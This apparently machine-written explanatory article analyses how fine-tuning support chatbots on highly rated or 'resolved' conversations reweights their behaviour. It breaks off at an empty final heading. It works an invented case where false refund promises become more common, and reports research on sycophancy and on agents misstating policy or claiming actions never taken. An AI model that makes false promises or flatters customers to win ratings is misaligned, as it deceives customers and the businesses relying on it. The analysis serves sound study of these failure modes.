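# Training support chatbots on top-rated conversations: how the filter optimizes the rating

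## Background: from support logs to a fine-tuned chatbot

Customer-support chatbots answer customers' questions in text, and many also look up orders, change bookings, issue refunds and pass difficult cases to human staff. These bots now often run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one fragment after another. A company can adapt a general-purpose model to its own support desk by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example conversations. The examples often come from the company's own records, which include both good and poor service, so the company has to decide which conversations the bot should copy.

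One inexpensive rule leaves that decision to the customers. The company keeps the conversations that customers rated highly, or that its software marked as resolved, and trains the bot to reproduce what the agent wrote in them. Machine-learning researchers call this filtered behavior cloning, because the bot imitates only the logged behavior that scored well. The training makes the bot more likely to write whatever earned the score. Although this looks like learning from good examples, a reply can earn a good score without being good service.

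### What a support log contains

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent for Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The paper's notation for a logged conversation lists what the record contains. The record starts with the state of the business before the customer writes, such as the status of an order. Each step after that includes what the agent could see, what it did, and what came back. The agent's action can be a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a command to other software to look something up or carry out an operation such as a refund. The record ends with the outcome.

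One refund inquiry from Saudi Arabia in August 2026 had 15 entries, including eight tool calls, and lasted five and a half minutes. The customer had paid for an order that the system never confirmed. The bot kept looking up a different order that had already arrived, and the conversation ended in a transfer to a human.

Two further entries record how a conversation went. In the developer interface for Fin, a support bot sold by the customer-service software company Intercom, one event reports a change of status, such as "escalated" or "resolved", and another fires when Fin asks the customer for a satisfaction rating. The status is available without a survey, but a score exists only if the customer gives one. A company's rating metric is whichever of the two it uses to select conversations. Neither directly measures good service. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi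 and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed conversation is not necessarily a solved problem.

### One conversation through the pipeline

Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues, in *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, publish a complete support conversation and the code that turns such conversations into training data. They wrote it for TensorZero, which makes open-source software for running language-model applications. The conversation takes place in the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent works in a mock shop. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

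The customer wanted to change the garden hose in an order that had not yet shipped. The agent, GPT-4.1, looked up the order, the available hoses and the customer's payment method, then offered five variants. The customer chose a blue vinyl hose at $90.43 to replace a green latex one at $99.51. The agent said the difference would be refunded, asked for confirmation and sent the change to the shop's system, which recorded a $9.08 refund to PayPal. The customer said thank you. The log included all of this, along with the working notes the agent wrote to itself between steps.

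The company then applies a filter, the rule that decides which logged conversations it uses for training. The only condition in the TensorZero script is that the metric named "reward" must exceed 0.5. GPT-4.1 had succeeded on 82% of the support tasks, so the pass rate, p, was about 0.82. The conversations that pass form the kept set, which here contains 332 demonstrations.

The script then sends the kept conversations to Google's fine-tuning service and specifies the model to train, a storage location, a region and a project name. It uses the reward only to filter the conversations, so the training job receives only their text.

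Finally, the company deploys the new model, perhaps on a small share of traffic at first. The new model's conversations enter the log, and the company can repeat the cycle. One pass through deployment, logging, filtering and retraining is a round.

The metric in this benchmark records whether the agent completed a simulated task, which is a stricter test than a customer's opinion. TensorZero's *Metrics & Feedback*, part of the software's documentation, lists "thumbs up" and "task success" as examples of one type of metric and star ratings as an example of another. A company can use the same code to select by customer satisfaction if it changes the name of the metric and perhaps the threshold.

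### The model as a policy

A language model handles text in tokens, fragments about the size of a word or smaller, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. Let x be the customer's problem and everything else the model is given before it replies, and let y be the reply. The model is then a policy, π(y | x), which assigns a probability to each possible reply y given x. Let π0 be the policy that produced the first logs.

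Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters so that the logged replies become more probable:

maximize Σ log π(y | x), summed over the agent's turns (x, y) in the kept set

The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum. It also gives equal proportional gains equal weight, so raising a reply's probability from 1% to 2% adds as much to the sum as raising it from 40% to 80%.

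Only the agent's side of the conversation is a training target. Jiang and colleagues multiply each token's term in the objective by 1 if the agent produced it and by 0 otherwise, so the customer's messages and the tool results serve only as context. *Before the Ticket* (2026), an account of a support assistant for users of a university's computing clusters, reports the same choice. In the garden-hose conversation, the targets would be the lookups, the notes, the list of five hoses, the request for confirmation and the closing courtesies. The objective treats all of these the same, whether or not they helped the conversation succeed.

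The model therefore picks up incidental habits along with useful ones. If a model wrongly promises to schedule a meeting, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends looking for training examples that teach it to claim abilities it lacks.

### Reward, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

A reward, r(x, y), is a number attached to a reply, higher for replies that the designer wants more of. A thumbs-up might count as 1 and anything else as 0. Reinforcement learning is training that aims at a high average reward:

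maximize J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | x)

Here E means the average over customers' problems and the replies that the model itself writes to them. Usually, the model writes several replies, a scorer grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, another guide for developers, contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which uses fixed "correct" answers and no grader.

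Both kinds of training move the policy away from where it started. The usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π0) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π0(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π(· | x)

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favors replies that the old one rarely gave. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the old bot answered a certain complaint with a refund 20% of the time and an explanation 80% of the time, and the new bot splits the two evenly. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. Engineers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so that training favors a large departure from the starting policy only if it increases the reward by more than the penalty.

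### Three sources of logs

Fine-tuning teaches a chatbot to copy the habits in the logged replies, which may come from human agents, another company's model or an earlier version of the bot.

Human staff are the oldest source of training replies. The fine-tuned model in *Before the Ticket* learned from resolved tickets at the computing center. But staff often know things the bot cannot look up, so a bot that imitates their replies may learn to assert facts it cannot check. Stoianov and colleagues, who built a support agent at the company T-Tech, checked 8,680 factual claims in 2,760 operator replies against the documents and customer records open to their bot. They could fully verify 74.8% of the claims. About half of the rest concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. A model fine-tuned on human replies with the unsupported claims removed still addressed the customer's need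 in only 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for one fine-tuned on filtered conversations by OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

That second model is an example of distillation, in which a smaller or cheaper model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Microsoft offers this as a standard use of stored outputs on its Azure cloud service. The customer filters a large model's outputs and trains a smaller model on the selection. Keeta's system began similarly, with a 31-billion-parameter open-weight model trained on conversations that GPT-5.4 had handled. Researchers do the same with simulated customers. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) started with complaint conversations handled by seven models and kept those that scored at least 3 on every measure of how fairly the agent had treated the customer. Manual screening then left 5,125 examples for fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight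 model.

Once the company replaces the outside model with its own, the outside model's logs stop, and the bot's own conversations become the main source of training data. Intercom has made this switch. According to its *Announcing Fin Apex*, Intercom first used a version of GPT to write Fin's answers, later Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0, and then its own model, Apex 1.0. Fin's product page says that the next model, Apex 2.0, builds on what the company learned from Apex 1.0 in production. Intercom's policy statement, *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025), specifies that the training data come from Fin's production conversations and exclude those between customers and human agents.

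Whose logs a bot trains on affects how much of its change in behavior comes from the filter. If the logs come from human staff or a stronger model, the bot's behavior would change even without filtering, because it would be imitating someone else. When it trains on its own logs, π0 is the bot itself, and most of the change comes from the filtering.

### Selection by rating in practice

Several firms that sell logging and training tools for language models recommend choosing training examples by user feedback. TensorZero's guide to supervised fine-tuning starts with collecting either demonstrations or outputs "with good metrics". LangChain's tutorial *LangSmith LLM Runs* calls selecting runs with positive user feedback "a common case". The documentation for LangSmith, LangChain's logging platform, suggests two rules to automate this. One sends every output with negative feedback to a queue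 for people to inspect. The other sends outputs with positive feedback to a dataset, on the reasoning that these are good examples, and the documentation describes no manual check for them.

Helicone, which also sells logging software, publishes the whole pipeline as code. Its filter keeps a reply if the request succeeded in less than five seconds and either the user clicked thumbs-up or an automatic accuracy score reached 90. In its guide, Helicone tells readers to fine-tune customer-service bots on highly rated responses, and promises a consistent brand voice and happier users.

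Some vendors also favor the "resolved" flag. Eberle's *Fine-Tuning for Customer Support Agents*, a guide from the support-software vendor Typewise, advises companies to start from resolved tickets but also to include encounters that fell short of their standards. When Intercom announced that it would train its own models, it described its aim on Fin's website as a bot that "learns from every successful resolution", beginning with the models that find and rank help articles.

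Intercom is good evidence that companies train support bots toward resolution, but weaker evidence that they do so by filtering. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained its answering model with reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, which makes resolution an explicit reward. Intercom's *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (2025) describes training data from about two million customer queries, selected by whether Fin had used an article in its answer and by a language model's relevance score. It does not mention resolution as a criterion, and Doyle's statement does not specify a filter by outcome.

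Some teams choose not to select conversations by rating. Jiang and colleagues included a conversation in their first training set only if a screening model that could see the tool results found no error in the agent's actions. They did not treat a low satisfaction score alone as proof of a defect. The vendors' guides show that tools for selecting by rating exist and that their makers recommend doing so, but not how many support desks follow the advice. The tools are also changing. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, while TensorZero's guide also covers fine-tuning through Google, Fireworks and Together.

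The choice of training examples can change a model a good deal. Jesson and colleagues fine-tuned models on only GPT-4.1's successful conversations and, separately, on all of its conversations. On a task of finding Wikipedia articles to check a claim, where only 36% of GPT-4.1's attempts had succeeded, filtering raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 35.7% to 43.3%. On the support tasks, where 82% had succeeded, filtering helped OpenAI's models, but the Gemini models did better without it. In every case, the fine-tuning job received conversations without scores. If the training code contains no reward, in what sense does the procedure optimize the rating?

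## What a high rating or a "resolved" flag records

Filtering for high ratings or "resolved" flags favors whatever produces them. Often that is real help, but customers also give high ratings, and companies mark conversations as resolved, for other reasons.

### Who answers the survey

Most customers never rate their conversation. *Mining the Minds of Customers from Online Chat Logs* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 173,886 American support chats between customers and human agents about Samsung's mobile products, collected over a year. Only 16% of the chats had a completed survey. Among the customers who answered, 45% were very satisfied and 14% very dissatisfied.

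More recent figures are lower and more lopsided. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) studied 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Customers rated 3,911 of them (5.55%) on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 2,755 fives and only 355 scores of 3 or lower. This is a ceiling effect, in which so many scores are at the maximum that the scale cannot separate excellent service from adequate service.

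Suppose the platform trained a bot on every conversation with a score of 4 or 5. That filter would keep 91% of the rated conversations but only 5% of all conversations, because a conversation without a rating cannot pass. The pass probability has two factors:

s(x, y) = P(the customer answers the survey) × P(the score is high, given an answer)

On the platform's averages, 5.55% of customers answer and 90.9% of those give a high score, so a conversation has about a 5% chance of passing the filter. Better service could raise the share of high scores by at most a tenth. A bot that persuaded twice as many customers to answer, with the same share of high scores, would double its chance of passing without serving anyone better.

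The customers who answer are not a random sample. On the fundraising platform, they had slightly longer conversations, sounded somewhat more positive and were more likely to have written by email. Agents also influence who answers. Park and colleagues report that Samsung's agents tended to ask for the survey when a chat seemed to have gone well. In the last quarter of each chat, the word "survey" had a frequency of 0.80 in agents' messages if the customer later gave an average or better score, and 0.29 if the customer was dissatisfied. Some of that gap may exist because angry customers disconnected before the agent could ask.

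### What moves the score

Potteiger reviews psychological research on how people rate an experience overall. They base the rating partly on their mood at that moment, and they give extra weight to the experience's emotional peak and its ending. In a support chat, a warm farewell may therefore affect the rating more than the fifteen minutes before it.

The Samsung chats fit this account. Park and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out dissatisfied customers, and its F1 score was 0.39 with measures of both sides' tone and 0.03 with only facts such as the length of the chat. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of dissatisfied customers the classifier found with the share of its flags that were correct. The most informative feature was the agent's tone in the last quarter of the chat. This does not prove that warmth raises ratings, because an agent is more likely to write "It was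 a pleasure assisting you" when a chat reaches an orderly end.

Scores also depend on the problem and on company policy, which the agent cannot change. One customer of the fundraising platform gave a 1 and complained about the product, calling the refund process "too convoluted" and asking why the transactions page had no button for it. *Was that helpful?* (2025), Intercom's article about how Fin interprets customers' replies, gives a similar example. The bot reports that it has canceled an order but cannot offer a refund, and the customer answers "Nope, try again". Intercom's scheme labels this negative feedback, even if the bot applied the shop's policy correctly. Such cases support the Keeta developers' decision not to treat a low score alone as proof of a defect.

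The timing of the survey also matters. Samsung's survey appeared when the chat ended, so a customer who had just heard that a refund was coming could rate only the promise of a refund. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a discussion evidueMaker (2026) started on Intercom's user forum, one participant pointed out that a customer can leave happy after Fin announces a refund, whether or not the refund goes through. The participant suggested comparing resolved conversations with the billing system, but nobody in the discussion had a figure for how often the two don't match.

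### When a conversation counts as resolved

A "resolved" flag needs no survey, so it covers many more conversations than ratings do. Companies define the flag differently, but under most definitions, a customer's silence counts as success under some conditions.

*Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) explains how Intercom counts resolutions by its AI agent, Fin, for which it charges companies $0.99 each. A resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "Ok thanks" after Fin's last answer, and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. A conversation that a customer leaves in frustration therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a human. If a company has set Fin to collect details before a handoff, a conversation can also count as resolved when the customer asks for a person and then stops replying. Intercom cancels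 the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

If the customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question, the conversation does not count as resolved, because Fin has not yet given an answer. This matters for training because when a customer with an ambiguous request gives up and leaves, a bot can earn the flag by guessing what the customer meant but not by asking.

Fin's marketing describes resolution rate more generously. *AI Resolution Rate* defines it as whether the problem was "genuinely solved", and criticizes "containment rate", another common metric, for counting it as a success when a customer gets a vague answer and leaves. Under Sher's rules, that customer would be an assumed resolution.

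Confirmed resolutions are better evidence, but a program still has to recognize the confirmation. In one example from Intercom, Fin told a customer with a locked card that only a human could unlock it, offered to connect one, and asked whether this was what the customer was looking for. The customer wrote "Yes please", and the language model that classified replies labeled this as praise for the answer. Intercom then had Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judge 5,000 exchanges. It agreed with about 86% of the classifier's "positive" labels. The judge can also be wrong, so the remaining 14% or so is a measure of disagreement rather than a true error rate.

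Salesforce charges $2 for each resolution by its Agentforce Help Agent. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a session counts as resolved only if it has at least two turns of messages, doesn't end with explicitly negative feedback, and either finishes without a handoff to a human or ends with explicitly positive feedback. A session counts as resolved when the customer's silence runs past the session limit, which is two hours for messaging and ten minutes for phone calls. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Salesforce executive Prasad Raje replied that the company has "no visibility into why" customers leave. In TechTarget's *Salesforce productizes its own customer service AI agent for users*, Raje says that a customer not needing human help is "a clear signal" that the agent has done its job.

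Zendesk, another support-software company, bills only for conversations that stay closed for 72 hours and that an AI evaluation confirms addressed the issue, according to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026). The rules vary by product. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* gives a default of two hours after the first message for its advanced messaging agents. In an older web widget, clicking on a preview of one suggested article can count as a resolution. Zendesk also treats one person's visits through different channels as separate interactions, so a customer who gives up on the chat and calls starts a new record.

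Other companies define resolution differently. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and a favorable verdict from a language model. According to TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game*, HubSpot charges if the customer does not escalate the case to a human within 72 hours. The article objects that vendors define the outcome they charge for. Two companies that train their bots on "resolved" conversations can therefore teach them different things.

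### Scores that a model infers

Surveys leave most conversations without a score, so some vendors use a language model to estimate one. *Inferred CSAT & Factors LLM*, from ServiceNow, which makes software for service departments, describes a seven-billion-parameter model that predicts customer satisfaction (CSAT) from a transcript. The model also lists factors behind the score, such as resolution, effort, empathy and confusion. ServiceNow trained it on labels from its own experts and reports an accuracy of 75% in English and 67% on conversations translated into Japanese. If the transcript includes the customer's own survey score, the model is likely to copy it.

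Fin's equivalent, the CX Score, covers every conversation, five times as many as surveys do, according to Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*. Fin's own AI assigns the score, and the same article warns that vendors have a conflict of interest when their AI grades their own bot, especially if the grade also determines the bill.

Inferred scores cover every conversation, so they don't depend on which customers answer the survey. They also replace the customer's judgment with a model's estimate based on the text. If the transcript contains only the messages, a false promise of a refund looks the same as a true one.

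### The study of 70,450 conversations

Potteiger's study is the most detailed public test of such estimates on support conversations. It used complete two-party conversations of at least three messages from November 2025 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 annotated them, with separate prompts for the customer's tone, whether the customer reported a concrete problem, and the customer's overall satisfaction from 1 to 5. The prompts included the conversation text but not the customer's rating. Potteiger works at Dimension Labs, whose platform ran the annotation, so the company has an interest in the result.

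The satisfaction estimate tracked customers' own ratings better than tone did. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.47, against 0.36 for tone. When the estimate flagged a customer as unhappy, it was right 51% of the time, against 29% for tone. The average rating also rose steadily with the estimate:

| Estimated satisfaction | Average customer rating | Share of customers who gave 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
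| 5 | 4.7 | about 3% |
| 4 | about 4.2 | about 20% |
| 3 | about 3.4–3.6 | about 35–47% |
| 2 | about 3.0 | about 54% |
| 1 | 2.0 | about 86% |

Tone and estimated satisfaction disagreed in 44% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the customer sounded neutral or negative, but GPT-5.4 estimated their satisfaction at 4 or 5. A company that selected conversations by cheerful language would therefore discard many that had gone well. In the largest group, 43,704 conversations or 62% of the total, customers reported a problem but still seemed satisfied.

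The estimate is much weaker as a filter than as a summary. It identified only 31% of the low ratings, so a filter based on it would have kept about 245 of the 355 conversations that customers had rated 3 or lower. In one of these, a customer wrote that the platform had taken a donation twice and that no refund was coming. The tone was neutral and GPT-5.4 estimated a 4, but the customer gave a 1 and called the experience "a definite run around".

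The study tested whether the estimates matched ratings, although Potteiger presents it as measuring whether customers were helped. It did not compare the estimates with records of refunds paid or accounts restored, and the problem flag shows that a customer raised an issue, not whether anyone fixed it. The figures therefore show how far tone diverges from satisfaction, but not how far satisfaction diverges from help, which is the gap that matters most for a bot trained on ratings.

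### Agreement and higher ratings

Experiments with AI advice give some idea of that second gap. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which online commenters had judged one person to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with the commenters. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

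In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses 9% higher on average. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Yet in the live conversations it left them 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that in the later version, published in *Science* with 2,405 participants, a neutral, machine-like tone did not remove the harmful effects. Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, so a support bot built on such a model may well be sycophantic from the start.

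*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a newer paper, suggests that people penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one without instructions, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. The paper also includes two studies with people. In one, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. In the other, 198 people got feedback from one of them on emails they had written, including a complaint to customer service about the wrong headphones.

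Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the sycophantic versions scored no higher than the model without instructions, and the finished emails did not differ significantly in quality. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated neutral or mildly affirming responses above critical ones, but gave lower ratings once the responses became openly sycophantic.

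If support customers behave similarly, filtering on ratings would do more to remove correct but unwelcome answers than to increase gushing praise. But the experiments used personal conflicts, political opinions and writing, whereas a customer can often check a support answer, for example by trying to log in. Agreement probably inflates ratings most where customers cannot check the answer, such as in a dispute over who is responsible for a fee.

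### The case for ratings

Companies have good reasons to use these metrics. Ratings cost almost nothing to collect, while expert labels take staff time. Ratings also come from the customer, who may know things the transcript doesn't show. The customer with the double donation knew that no refund had arrived, and the rating reflected this, while the tone and GPT-5.4's estimate did not.

Ratings often reflect whether the customer was helped. Customers' remarks for the fundraising platform's lowest-rated conversations include "never resolved, wasted my time" and a complaint that the answer was wrong. Resolution flags can also be mostly right. On Intercom's forum, a participant whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month said they audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given a workable answer that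 the customer did not follow or did not like. This is one company's informal check, and Fin can miss customers who return by email or telephone, but it is some evidence that the flag is informative.

Pay-per-resolution pricing gives vendors a reason to inflate the count and buyers a reason to check it. Salesforce says it will supply full transcripts if a customer disputes a charge.

### Good service, pleasing behavior and luck

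Suppose a customer writes that a shop has charged her card twice, and she later rates the conversation 5. The bot may have found the duplicate charge, reversed it and told her when to expect the money. That is good service, and the bot's courtesy in explaining things is part of it, so a company that trains on this conversation gets the kind of example it wanted.

The bot may instead have pleased her without helping. It could have promised a refund without issuing one, or refunded a charge that was really for a second order, which benefits her at the shop's expense and against its policy. It could have agreed that the shop was careless before checking whether it was. It could also have waited until she said thank you and then asked for five stars, which makes her more likely to leave a high rating.

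Or she may have given the 5 for reasons that had nothing to do with the reply. Perhaps she was in a good mood, or her bank had already reversed the charge, or she would have given any polite answer a 5. To the company, such a rating is luck, even when it has a clear cause.

All of these conversations enter the kept set with the same score. Over many conversations about the same problem, luck tends to cancel out, because a customer's good mood is as likely to follow one reply as another. Luck can still change the mix of problems in the kept set, since customers with easy problems are more likely to be satisfied. Good service and pleasing behavior do not cancel out, because each makes a reply more likely to pass the filter. Selection therefore favors both, and the score does not distinguish between them.

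## How the filter changes what the model imitates

Suppose the company has unlimited logs and a model that can copy them perfectly. If it trained the model on all the old bot's conversations, the new bot would behave exactly like the old one. If it trained only on the conversations the filter kept, the new bot would behave as the old one did in those conversations.

### The reweighting formula

Take all the logged conversations about one problem, x, and assume for now that each contains a single reply. The old bot gives reply y with probability π0(y | x), and that reply passes the filter with probability s(x, y). The chance that a conversation contains y and also passes is the product of the two. Adding up these products over all possible replies gives p(x), the pass rate for problem x. Dividing the product for y by p(x) gives the share of y among the kept conversations about x:

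π1(y | x) = π0(y | x) × s(x, y) / p(x)

This is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new information, in this case that the conversation passed the filter. A model that perfectly imitates the kept conversations learns π1, because the fine-tuning objective is highest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Any other policy π scores lower by an average of KL(π1 ‖ π) per reply.

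The first factor, π0(y | x), is the probability that the old bot gives reply y to problem x. If the old bot never gave a certain reply, this factor is zero, so filtering cannot introduce a reply that was missing from the logs. The second factor, s(x, y), is how often the reply passes the filter. The formula divides by p(x), the average pass rate of the old bot's replies to the same problem, so a reply becomes more common if it passes more often than average and less common if it passes less often. If customers became more generous and every reply's chance of passing doubled, s and p(x) would both double and the new policy would be the same.

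The formula is well established in reinforcement learning research. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derived it in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) for models that imitate whatever behavior led to a chosen score. Russo applies it to language models in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) and gives a positive human rating as one possible test of success. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues reach the same result from the training objective in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025). They show that fine-tuning only on the good examples fits a reward-weighted version of the policy that produced the data.

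### A refund that policy forbids

In an invented example, customers ask for a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. The old bot usually tells them so. Sometimes it offers something the policy permits, such as store credit, and sometimes it falsely promises the refund. The false promise gets the highest ratings because customers rate the conversation before they find out that no money is coming.

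| Reply | Old bot's share | Pass probability | Kept, per 1,000 conversations | New bot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest refusal | 70% | 0.2 | 140 | 43.75% |
| Permitted alternative | 20% | 0.5 | 100 | 31.25% |
| False promise | 10% | 0.8 | 80 | 25% |

The filter keeps 320 of the 1,000 conversations, a pass rate of 32%. The false promise passes 2.5 times as often as the average reply (0.8 / 0.32), so its share rises from 10% to 25% in one round. The permitted alternative's share also grows, by a factor of about 1.6, which is a real improvement in service. Both gains come from the share of honest refusals.

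The company chose only a rating threshold, and no one wrote or approved a false promise as a model answer. An employee who read the kept set might not notice the problem, since three in four conversations are honest and most customers who received false promises were satisfied. The filter discarded 560 honest refusals but only 20 false promises, and the employee would not see this difference because the discarded conversations are no longer in the training data.

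A language model writes one token at a time, and the same rule applies to each token. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives that the filter multiplies a token's probability by the chance of passing the filter after that token, divided by the chance just before it. Suppose the old bot opened its false promises with "Certainly" and its other two replies with "Unfortunately", and treat each word as one token. Before the first word, the chance of passing is 32%. After "Certainly" it is 80%, so that word becomes 2.5 times as likely. After "Unfortunately" it is about 27%, so that word's probability falls from 90% to 75%. Among the replies that begin with "Unfortunately", the share that offer an alternative rises from 22% to 42%. The whole increase in false promises comes from the first word, because the old bot already followed "Certainly" with a promise every time.

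### Which problems stay in the training data

The formula compares replies to the same problem. The filter also changes how often each problem appears in the kept set. A problem's share of the kept set is its share of traffic multiplied by p(x) / p, where p is the pass rate over all conversations.

Suppose half the shop's traffic is password resets, which pass the filter 90% of the time, and the other half is the refund disputes above, which pass 32% of the time. Of 1,000 conversations, the filter keeps 450 resets and 160 disputes. Disputes are 50% of the traffic but only about 26% of the training data.

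Adding more resets does not change how the perfect imitator replies to disputes, because those replies depend only on the proportions among the kept disputes. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between each input and its output does not. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a paper about medical prediction, states that a correctly specified model, meaning one that can represent the true relation, still reaches the best predictions if it has enough data. A model that is too constrained may fit only some inputs well, and then the mix matters.

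A real support bot has limited data and uses one set of parameters for all problems. Most of the training signal in this example comes from resets, so training can favor a change that improves replies to resets even if it makes replies to disputes somewhat worse. The training data also contains fewer kinds of dispute. It is less clear how much this matters for large neural networks. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that most studies finding no need to correct the mix assumed the model could represent the true relation.

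Experiments on mathematics suggest how large the shift can be. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a well-known training set whose makers had a model attempt each question several times and kept the correct solutions. The hardest questions were the most common in the original collection, but over half of them were missing from the training set, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of its solutions. Many of these losses were probably avoidable, since models given enough attempts could solve more than 99% of questions on a related test.

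*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift in a model that reads both images and text and was trained on its own correct answers to mathematics problems. The original problems were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the kept set and the hardest was nearly absent. The researchers then repeated the kept answers to harder questions until every question in the kept set appeared equally often. After five rounds, this version answered 45.67% of test questions correctly, against 42.79% with ordinary filtering. The gain of almost three points came only from repeating examples, so the mix had been lowering the model's accuracy.

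These experiments kept only correct answers and allowed several attempts per question. A support bot normally gets one attempt at each customer's problem, and if that conversation fails the filter, the problem disappears from the training data unless another customer has the same problem.

### One score for many turns

Most support conversations have several turns, but the customer gives one rating for the whole conversation. The reweighting formula still applies to each turn if x includes everything said so far and s(x, y) is the chance that the whole conversation passes the filter. But every agent turn in a kept conversation becomes a training target, including turns with mistakes.

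Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel. The bot says the shop accepts returns for 30 days, when the limit is 14, and then finds the parcel. The customer is pleased and rates the conversation 5, so it passes the filter. The wrong deadline then becomes a training target with the same weight as the successful search.

Filtering by rating makes a mistake rarer only if the mistake lowers ratings. Over many conversations, its effect on the wrong deadline therefore depends on how customers react. If they don't notice the error, conversations with the wrong deadline pass the filter as often as those with the right one, and the new bot repeats the error at the old rate. The error becomes rarer if customers notice it and give lower scores, and more common if they like the longer deadline.

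Customers do overlook mistakes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 exchanges between users and language models and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. The sample is small, but it fits the expectation that people catch errors mainly on subjects they know, and a customer rarely knows a company's policies better than the company's bot should.

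A stricter test of success does not solve this. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how agents reached their successes in τ-bench, the benchmark that produced the garden-hose conversation. The study ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks, then used GPT-5 to judge each transcript for violations such as misstating a policy, reporting data wrongly or claiming actions the agent had not taken. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained at least one violation. A filter on task success would have kept all of these conversations. The exact figures depend on an AI judge and a demanding standard, which also counts leaving a customer's direct question unanswered as a violation.

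Long conversations also distort what the model learns, because the objective sums over the agent's turns. A conversation with 30 turns contributes ten times as many targets as one with three. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports an extreme case with coding agents. The researchers kept only attempts that passed every software test, yet training on some of them made the model much worse. In those attempts, the agent had repeatedly read the same files piece by piece, and each repetition counted as another example to copy. Filtering out attempts with many repeated actions removed the worst of them. Conversations in which a support bot asks for the order number three times before helping could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

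The filter also throws away good turns. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer screens, notes that failed attempts often contain correct steps. Similarly, a support bot may diagnose a fault correctly but get a low rating because the warranty has expired. The filter then discards the diagnosis along with the rest of the conversation.

In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single final score leaves out. They used reinforcement learning to train customer-service agents with a simulated customer. One group of agents learned only from whether the task succeeded. The other group also received credit or blame for each stretch of work, based on the customer's next reaction, such as confirming or challenging a proposal. Across nine sets of tasks, the extra feedback raised the average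 success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The largest gains came in telecom support. In a single-run test on the smaller model, the telecom gain vanished when the researchers randomized whether reactions counted as good or bad, so the content of the reactions mattered. However, the simulated customer labeled its own reactions, which real customers don't do.

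### What luck does

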